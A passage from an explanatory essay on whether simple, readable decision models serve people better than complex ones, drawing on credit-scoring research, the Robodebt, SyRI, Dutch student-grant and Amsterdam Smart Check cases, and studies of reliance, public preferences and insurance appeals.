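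Now suppose the regulator is worried about a recession and thinks the credit line lowers the chance of repayment by two points. The complex model is then wrong by six points and the simple one by two, so the simple model is better. But the regulator could instead ask for a summary that includes the credit line, then set the credit line's weight and let the lender use everything else. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explanation. It covers the variables the regulator and lender disagree about, whereas most explanation tools pick the variables that best describe the model overall.

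### What the complex model gained

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables to predict who would repay over the next two years. The simple one was a linear regression on five variables. Each model approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The table shows the gap in approval rates between white and minority applicants, in percentage points, and the mean squared error of the predictions, where lower is better.

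| Model | Approval gap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restrictions | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, as the lender prefers | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, as the regulator prefers | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

Without restrictions, the complex model had 15% less error than the lender's simple model but a much larger approval gap. With a targeted explanation, the gap almost disappeared and the model kept just under half of its accuracy advantage. In a separate test that simulated a healthy economy, the unrestricted complex model approved 53% of the people who went on to default, compared with 63% for the simple model. The complex model also approved slightly more of the people who repaid.

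The five-variable model is a weak comparison, though, because people can read additive models with far more variables, so a bank could build a much better readable model. The results show that a lender loses a lot by using a very short model, but not how much it would lose by using the best readable one. Everyone in the main sample had also already obtained a card, so the data are less informative about applicants whom lenders usually turn down.

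The theory also places heavy demands on the regulator, which must know what it disagrees with the lender about, have good data on the same population, and receive an honest summary. If the disagreement is large and spread over hundreds of variables, a short summary will miss most of it, and a simple model may be the better choice.

The biggest limitation for a refused applicant is that the explanation goes to the regulator. She can't use it to check whether the bank's facts about her are right, so she still needs the letter giving the bank's reasons.

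### How leaving out a factor can hurt disadvantaged applicants

In that study, the lender's simple model had a smaller approval gap than its unrestricted complex one. But in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that, under certain conditions, for any simple rule there is a more complex one that is at least as accurate and fair however many people the lender approves, and better on both for some number of approvals. They measure fairness by the share of approvals that go to the disadvantaged group.

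Suppose a lender can make 60 loans and has 200 applicants, half from a rich district and half from a poor one. The chance that someone repays depends only on whether she has a steady job and a good record of paying rent. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Applicant has | Chance of repaying | Rich district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and rent record | 90% | 45 people | 15 people |
| Job only | 70% | 25 | 15 |
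| Rent record only | 60% | 15 | 20 |
| Neither | 40% | 15 | 50 |

Under a simple rule, the lender considers only whether someone has a job. A hundred people do, and the lender lends to 60 of them, chosen at random. On average, 18 of the loans go to the poor district and 49.2 borrowers repay.

The lender could instead start with the 15 people from the poor district who have both a job and a good rent record, then choose the other 45 at random from the remaining people with jobs. About 23 loans would then go to the poor district, and 49.8 borrowers would repay. The simple rule had treated those 15 people like everyone else with a job, so they had no way to show that they were better risks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point about a college that stops reading application essays. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays lose their chance to stand out.

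They also prove that simplifying a rule can create a reason to discriminate. If the lender knows about both jobs and rent, the district doesn't help it predict who will repay. If it looks only at jobs, the district does help, because more of the people with jobs in the rich district also pay their rent on time. Of those with jobs, 82.9% repay in the rich district, compared with 80% in the poor district. A lender that cared only about repayment would give all 60 loans to people in the rich district.

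Something similar may have happened in hiring. Some American states and cities barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records, partly to help people with convictions. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after these bans. Employers who could no longer see the record may have used race to guess who had one.

### Where the fairness result stops

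The better rule in the lending example used the applicant's district. If the groups were races instead of districts, American law would forbid a lender to use them this way. Without knowing the district, the obvious complex rule is to lend to the 60 people who have both a job and a good rent record. Of these, 54 repay, but only 15 loans go to the poor district, fewer than under the simple rule. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with the same pattern. So the theorem doesn't mean that a lender will treat disadvantaged people better by switching to its most accurate model.

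Blattner and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their regulator uses data on race to set the weights in the summary, but the finished model does not use an applicant's race. This approach reduced the gap and was more accurate than the simple models, but that does not settle whether a lender may legally tune a model this way.

The theorem also assumes that the disadvantaged group's share of applicants shrinks at every step up in quality, not just that the group is worse off on average. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the disadvantaged group has a lower average but more of the very best applicants. In that case, a score that leaves out a factor can't be improved on both counts.

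Two other assumptions matter more in practice. The first is that someone knows the true chance of repayment for every combination of facts. With 518 variables no lender does, and a complex model trained on too little data can be less accurate than a simple one. The second is that simple rules ignore some facts and give everyone in the resulting category the same average score. The proof therefore doesn't cover a readable scorecard that keeps all the useful factors and adds up their points. This makes the result a better argument against dropping informative factors than against readable models in general.

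### Gaming a published score

If a bank published its scorecard, applicants could also try to game it. The woman who was 40 points short might move her card balance to a relative's card for a week before the bank checks her file. She would gain points for low borrowing without becoming more likely to repay. If enough people did this, the factor would stop predicting repayment, and the bank would have to charge everyone more or find another factor.

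But she could also gain those points by paying off the balance, which the bank should welcome. This is the kind of recourse Freiesleben and colleagues intend, because it makes her more likely to repay the loan as well as get it. A bank can encourage this by choosing factors that people can't easily change without becoming safer borrowers. For example, it could use her average debt over the past year instead of her debt on one day.

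Secrecy also protects lenders less than they might expect, because refusal letters must already name the main factors, even when the model is complex. A lender still worried about disclosure can follow the approach the CJEU allowed and explain which facts counted and how, without revealing the exact points. The applicant can then check her file for errors, even though she can't recalculate her score.

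The objection that giving reasons helps people game the system is much stronger when the system looks for fraud. Someone applying with a stolen identity has no honest way to improve her score, so the reasons the bank gives can only help her avoid detection next time. The AI Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit.

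## Welfare checks: simple and explainable systems that failed

A readable formula isn't enough to make welfare decisions legitimate. This matters especially because someone in dispute with a welfare office can't go to another government, the way someone refused a loan can try another bank. Australia used a one-line calculation to demand money that hundreds of thousands of people did not owe, and the Dutch student finance agency used three plain rules that led to discrimination for over ten years. Amsterdam then built a model that people could read and tested it for bias, but still had to abandon it.

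### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australia pays benefits every two weeks, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually has only yearly figures. In 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government began comparing those figures with the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the two did not match and Centrelink had no better information, it spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights.

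Suppose a student claims welfare benefits from July to December and earns nothing. From January to June she works, earns A$26,000 and claims no benefits. Both periods fall in the same Australian tax year, which runs from July to June.

| | What she earned per fortnight | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |

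The yearly total is correct, but the figure for every fortnight is wrong. Under invented rules, simpler than the real ones, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On a fortnightly income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$50, so Centrelink would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. It would bill her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

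Averaging works for people with steady earnings all year. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the later public inquiry, explains in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to get a false result because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

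### Why the debts were unlawful

The government could demand repayment only if it had evidence of an overpayment, and an average does not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and broke the legal rules for calculating income. In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded that averaging could not prove the debt, and the court declared it invalid.

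The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Centrelink staff who noticed a mismatch used to ask employers for pay records, but under Robodebt the recipient had to explain it herself. Because the scheme went back to 2010–11, she might need payslips from a job she had left six years earlier. If she did not reply or could not find the payslips, Centrelink could use the average and treat the result as a debt.

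Huang and Grote expect a deployer to show that its method is reliable, and the Australian government had not done that either. It could have tested the method by taking a sample of people whose fortnightly pay it knew, averaging their income and counting the false debts that resulted.

Robodebt was a simple model that operated with a great deal of autonomy. The arithmetic was no harder than before, but the government had removed much of the human work that used to catch errors.

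### Appeals that did not stop the scheme

The simple formula helped people who appealed, because tribunal members who had the payslips could see within minutes what was wrong. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal's first level rejected averaging in many decisions, but the scheme continued until 2019.

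Those decisions cancelled only the debts of the people who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, and the government did not appeal its losses to the higher level, where a published ruling could have drawn attention to the problem. Someone who got a letter in 2018 therefore had no easy way to learn that others had already won the same argument.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each (The New Daily, 2023). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Prime Minister of Australia puts the number of victims above 500,000 and accuses earlier ministers of ignoring repeated warnings from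 public servants and legal experts. The accusation comes from the ministers' political opponents, but the inquiry also heard evidence that officials had ignored legal advice.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became policy. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

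Victims had already settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, though most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. SBS reports that Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and suggested raising benefit payments instead, while one welfare group said victims still needed compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

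### SyRI: a Dutch system nobody could check

A Dutch court had meanwhile rejected a welfare system for the opposite fault, secrecy. From 2014 the Dutch government used SyRI ("system risk indication") to combine personal data from different databases and pick out people whose profiles looked unlikely. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes it as a secret algorithm that the government introduced despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on new laws.

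Campaigners sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. So neither the judges nor the people SyRI had flagged could check how it worked.

The judgment gave public bodies a strong reason to prefer rules they could publish. But the agency that pays Dutch student grants had been using such rules since 2012, and the rules discriminated against students.

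### Three rules for choosing which students to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. Some claim it while still living at home, so the student grants agency, DUO, sends inspectors to check. It used three facts to decide whom to check first: the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address.

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study that DUO commissioned from a Dutch non-profit, gives the formula:

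risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on education and ranges from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for those in the lowest levels of vocational training. R₂ comes from a table that combines age and distance. R₃ is an adjustment based on the student's age in different records and how long she has lived away from home. DUO counted scores of 60 or more as high risk.

Suppose a university student and a vocational student have the same age, distance and adjustment, and R₂ + R₃ comes to 70 for both. The university student scores 56, which is in the average category, while the vocational student scores 84, which is very high risk. The formula does not include the students' nationality or their parents' country of birth.

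In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they had represented in disputes over these checks. Of 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. This was alarming, but it was weak evidence because students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who don't. DUO had no data on students' backgrounds, so the first audit couldn't measure the disparity.

In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied group totals covering more than 300,000 grant recipients. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals to compare students of Dutch origin with students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The figures are for 2014.

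| What happened to the student | How many times as likely for students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| The rules rated her high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected her for a home visit | 6.2 |
| She had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

The rules doubled the chance of a high-risk rating for students with a non-European background, but much of the disparity arose when staff chose from the ranked list. Even among students rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that this came from prejudice among individual officials. Staff were instructed to look for students registered near their parents, although the rules had already counted that distance. They were also instructed to exempt student houses. The lists showed students' names, which could have influenced staff without their noticing.

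DUO kept people in charge of the selection instead of relying on a crude score alone, and this made the disparity larger. It also made the process harder to audit, because staff could depart from the ranking and followed no single protocol that an auditor could rerun.

### Did simplicity help to expose the discrimination?

DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Even so, Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the education ministry, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or civil society groups had warned DUO that the criteria could be biased. DUO reviewed its own profile after another scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It checked only whether the rules directly used a protected characteristic and concluded that they did not.

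Detecting the disparity required knowing who lived near their parents and who went into vocational training, as well as reading the rules. The lawyers' client lists raised suspicion, and the national statistics confirmed it. The system's simplicity then helped the auditors find the cause. With four types of education, five age groups and eight known distance bands, there were only 160 combinations. The auditors could calculate the share of students with a non-European background in each one and show that vocational education and short distances caused most of the disparity in the scores.

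In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could have found the problem without data on migration background. Their program repeatedly divides students into groups with similar education, age and distance, each time splitting the group in which the risk ratings vary most. It then checks the differences on students it did not use to form the groups. The program found a group of 35,042 students, half of whom DUO's rules had rated high risk, compared with 3% in a second group made up entirely of university students.

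The researchers then used the national statistics to estimate that 41% of the first group had a non-European background, against 10% of the second. DUO could have run this test years earlier. The program needs only the inputs and the ratings, so it would work equally well on a black box. It also can't show by itself that a difference is unlawful. A person has to notice that students who live near their parents might also share other traits, such as a non-European background.

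Under European law, a neutral rule that disadvantages one group can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. DUO's rules were hard to defend by this test. Officials had chosen the criteria in workshops in 2010, largely from experience and common sense. They based the weights on 934 students, but nobody could find documents showing how they had selected them. In random samples from 2014 and 2017, Algorithm Audit found too little evidence that education or age predicted misuse.

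Distance did predict it, at least for some bands. But distance was also one of the two factors most responsible for the disparity, so DUO could not have solved the problem by dropping only the rules that lacked support.

The simplest alternative would have been to choose students at random. In the random sample from 2014, 3.6% had claimed wrongly, compared with 38.9% of those DUO selected in the usual way that year. To find 100 wrongful claims, inspectors would have to visit about 2,780 randomly chosen students, including 2,680 who had done nothing wrong, compared with about 257 students chosen by DUO's process, including 157 who had done nothing wrong. Random selection spreads the burden fairly but makes it much larger. It would still be worth doing on a small scale, because it gives an agency data that doesn't depend on whom it already suspects.

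Without such data, the checks can seem justified by their own results. If inspectors visit one group more often, they will find more misuse in it, just as police find more crime where they patrol more. The random samples were too small to show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often than other students.

The government apologised in 2024 and announced a €61 million compensation plan. That October, a court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profiling discriminated by social class as well as race, and discusses plans to bring risk profiling back.

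### Why Amsterdam wanted a model it could explain

Amsterdam had also used a simple score for welfare applicants, which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019 the city began work on a replacement called Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained several versions of the model. Their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

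Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city hoped Smart Check would take over the first review, send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real errors. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

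After the earlier scandals, the city wanted to be able to show which facts had led to a flag, so it chose an explainable boosting machine, the later version of the additive model that doctors could edit in the pneumonia study. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

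The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce any unfairness in whom caseworkers had suspected. The city also admitted that the staff who labelled cases as worth investigating had used subjective judgement, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

### The welfare clients' objections

The city presented the plan in autumn 2021 to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes people on benefits and their advocates. After their comments, the developers cut the number of inputs and removed age. The members still objected, writing in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm to screen every applicant was disproportionate.

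The council objected to scoring every applicant for suspicion, and no choice of model could have resolved that objection. An explainable score helped the city describe how it would screen people, but didn't settle whether it should. The project's manager thought the council was too emotional about the subject ever to agree. The city's later account, openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, says that the council gave "valuable input" but omits that it asked the city to stop.

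### Correcting one bias and finding another

The city first tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Per 1,000 people in each group, the results for nationality were:

| | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationals | 346 | 137 | 40% |
| Other nationals | 530 | 177 | 33% |

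The city had decided that a fair model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in every group. By that measure, the model was unfair to foreigners, who were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. But among the people the model flagged, it was wrong more often about Dutch people. When the share of applications that need investigating differs between groups, developers generally can't make both measures equal across groups.

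The choice between them is political, because no property of the model determines which measure to use. The city chose its measure because a needless investigation harms the applicant, which is a good reason.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with real errors and more to Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants without errors. This nearly removed the gap between the two groups. The model also looked 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. However, the correction made it less fair to full-time parents, whom the city had not tried to protect.

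The city then tested the model on nearly 1,600 new applications over about three months in 2023. It flagged more people for investigation than before, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners.

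Part of the failure is easy to explain. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the cut-off too low and could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if there were equal numbers of male and female applicants and the model wrongly flagged 160 people, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men. A difference that small could easily disappear in the next three months.

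The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The MIT Technology Review article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the first review, so nobody could compare the two on the same applicants. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, says an enforcement officer checked each flag afterwards. If so, the city knew less about the applications that neither the model nor a person had flagged.

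### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Dropping the model was still reasonable, because it had not done better than the caseworkers and would have applied any mistake to every applicant. But the city had tested the caseworkers for bias only because it was building a model to replace them. It promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed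 it several times.

The public record of the project is also misleading. Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still says that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. The pilot did not support these claims.

### Errors that nobody could appeal

Because Smart Check used a readable model, the journalists could invent an applicant and see how each fact changed the score. But reading the model did not reveal its bias. In the pneumonia study, doctors spotted the asthma error because they already knew that asthma was dangerous, whereas nobody could tell from the points for three registered addresses that Smart Check would wrongly flag more women. The city found that out by counting errors in each group, which it could also have done with a black-box model.

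Appeals could not have corrected many of these errors either. A student visited by inspectors for no reason kept her grant, and an Amsterdam applicant cleared by investigators could still get her benefit, so neither had a decision to overturn. Algorithm Audit found that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. The appeal process was therefore fair to students who objected, but its outcomes did not reveal the discrimination in who was visited.

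A welfare office therefore needs other safeguards before it starts using a simple formula. Centrelink needed legal authority and proof of each debt, and DUO needed figures on whom its inspectors were visiting. Amsterdam collected such figures and stopped using its system within months of finding a problem, whereas DUO used its public, three-factor rules for more than ten years.

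## Experiments and appeal records: whether people use and want simpler systems

A readable system prevents mistakes only if somebody reads it, notices a problem and acts on it. Doctors did this with the asthma rule, but DUO's rules were public for more than ten years before anyone measured how they affected students with a migration background. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works, and have surveyed people on whether they would give up accuracy for an explanation. Records from American health insurers show how often people challenge a refusal.

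### Pricing flats with a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up a price from each flat's features. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either the whole calculation or only the resulting price. Both models predicted the same rounded price for nearly every flat, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

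The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, participants looked at a flat, guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature calculation were the best at guessing the model's price, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. On ordinary flats, both groups would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

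The researchers made up the last flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, as it would for a large family home. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

In the third experiment, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who could see the calculation again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the groups did not differ significantly when there was one. The researchers suspect that the figures in the calculation distracted participants from the flat itself. This would also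 explain why, in the first two experiments, people who saw all eight features and their weights made the least accurate estimates of any group with a model.

A deployer with any kind of model could both flag unusual cases and ask staff for their own judgement before showing them the model's, although the second remedy takes more time.

The participants were members of the public paid $2.50 or less, and they used one kind of model for one task. A doctor knows far more about asthma than most of them knew about Manhattan property. The experiments also tested people who use a model rather than people affected by its decisions. A seller who knows that a cupboard was counted as the third bathroom has a motive to check that line of the calculation.

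Because the model was readable, the researchers could see its large figure for bathrooms and invent a flat to exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The pneumonia team also found the error in its model by examining it before using it on patients. Readability therefore seems more useful to people who inspect a model in advance than to staff who see it beside each case.

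Language models may make overreliance worse, because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Adding explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. The experiment did not test simple models, since a language model's explanation is text it generates and may not reflect how it reached the answer. But the results suggest that people benefit from being able to check something outside the model, like the published guidelines in the FDA's kidney example.

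### What two citizens' juries chose

People affected by an AI decision might want an explanation even if explanations don't help people catch errors. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing from experts and discussing four uses of AI.

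For each use, the jurors chose between three systems. The first could explain its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert and could show which facts mattered, but not how they mattered. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave almost no explanation of its decisions.

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | Almost no explanation, most accurate |
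|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Choosing job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

In medicine, nearly everyone wanted the most accurate system. In criminal justice, full explanation got the most votes but not a majority. In hiring, the preference for the middle system came mainly from the Coventry jury, where 14 of the 18 people chose it. The Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems.

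Jurors cared less about accuracy in hiring because they didn't think there was always one best person for a job. They wanted explanations partly so that rejected applicants could do better next time. They also hoped explanations would help people find bias, a worry they raised much less about medicine.

The jurors in the kidney vote were mostly thinking about patients who get a kidney. One group compared a match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came out. Someone who has waited six years and sees another patient get the kidney is more likely to want a reason. This may help explain why the vote seems to conflict with the American public's rejection of LYFT, the allocation formula that patients and doctors found too complicated. LYFT's critics also objected to how it treated older patients, which was not an issue in the jury's choice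 between accuracy and explanation.

The witnesses also differed between cases. A kidney patient and a stroke charity worker spoke about the medical cases, while recruiters and criminal justice experts spoke about the others, which may explain some of the difference. The 36 jurors were too few to give precise percentages for the whole country, but they had much more time to think than people answering a survey. The ICO helped fund the study and drew on the results for its guidance with The Alan Turing Institute.

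Doctors may not want the same thing as patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred AI that could explain itself. But nobody asked those physicians whether they would accept less accuracy in exchange, and they may be held responsible for the result.

### High stakes make people want both

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about this choice in seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. In the first, participants rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in 20 uses, from reviewing parole to organising photos. Their ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision itself and AI that only made recommendations to a person. People will therefore probably still want explanations when a deployer leaves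 the final decision to staff.

The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of what the AI was allocating, in five cases that included vaccines and seats for standby passengers. People thought explanations were more important when the stakes were high or there wasn't enough for everyone. When the researchers varied the AI's accuracy between 60% and 90%, people rated explanations as more than moderately important at every level.

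When people had to choose between accuracy and explanation, however, they favoured accuracy on average. They moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but could not explain itself and one that could explain itself completely but was not at all accurate. They favoured accuracy slightly more when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made them want explanations more.

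The effect of stakes was tiny in the largest study, which had 1,344 participants. If you picked two people at random, one who had read about high stakes and one who had read about low stakes, the first would lean further towards accuracy only about 52% of the time. The effect of scarcity was even smaller.

The slider also offered an odd choice, because a system that is never accurate is useless however well its decisions can be explained. A benefits office is more likely to choose between systems that are 96% and 94% accurate, and these answers give little evidence of how many people would accept that loss. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made accuracy more appealing.

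A bigger problem with both the juries and the surveys is that the researchers presented each system's accuracy as certain. Test results on old records can mislead, as in the pneumonia project, so a juror who votes for the most accurate system has not necessarily agreed to one that only looks most accurate.

### Feeling that a decision is fair

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) used an imagined loan application to test how explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision each affected 267 people's views of its fairness. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. So adding a human reviewer may not satisfy people, but this was one study of an imagined loan, and a real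 conversation with someone who can change the decision might matter more.

In an online experiment, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than the effect of describing the algorithm as very biased against particular groups. A lender that surveys its customers may therefore find that the people it approved think its system is fair, even if it is biased.

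These studies measure whether people believe an institution is legitimate (descriptive legitimacy), so they can't establish that it deserves that belief. Robodebt would have been unlawful even if every recipient had thought the letters were fair. People can also be wrong about how complicated a system is. Nussberger and colleagues mention a case in which officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" for giving administrators Covid vaccines before frontline health workers. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

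Telling people that they can appeal may also make a procedure seem fairer even if hardly anyone does so.

### Most patients don't appeal

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional government insurance. For many treatments, patients or their doctors must first request the insurer's permission. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Insurers therefore reversed only about 9% of all refusals, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

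The success rate alone can be misleading. The table compares those figures with refusals for three kinds of care after a hospital stay, and with another group of insurance plans. The nursing home figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. Henry's article for the American Medical Association, *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, gives the figures for long-term hospitals and rehabilitation from a companion report. The last row, from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), covers bills for treatment patients had already received.

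| What the insurer refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advance requests, Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | about a third | 43% | 14% |
| Long-term hospital, June 2024 | about a third | 36% | 12% |
| Bills, HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

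Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as appeals over long-term hospitals. But people appealed a smaller share of the nursing facility refusals, so insurers reversed only a slightly larger share of them overall.

### How many wrong refusals remain

These figures don't show how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. The people who appeal may have the best cases. A successful appeal may also include a document missing from the original request, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse initially.

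The best evidence comes from a review that covered refusals whether or not anyone had appealed them. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports on a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked 247 refused requests for treatment against Medicare's rules, and doctors reviewed those that raised a medical question. The investigators estimated that 13.3% of refused requests met the rules. Insurers had reversed only 2.8% of refusals as wrong within three months.

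Across the 15 insurers, that comes to about 1,630 wrong refusals in the week. About 340 were reversed. The other 1,290, or about four in five, still stood three months later because nobody had successfully challenged them and the insurer had not noticed the mistake. Every wrong refusal in the sample that a patient or doctor had appealed was overturned. The sample was small, so the true share left standing could be noticeably higher or lower.

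The formula for surviving errors needs another term to show this:

errors that survive = error rate × (1 − share of errors challenged × share of those challenges that succeed)

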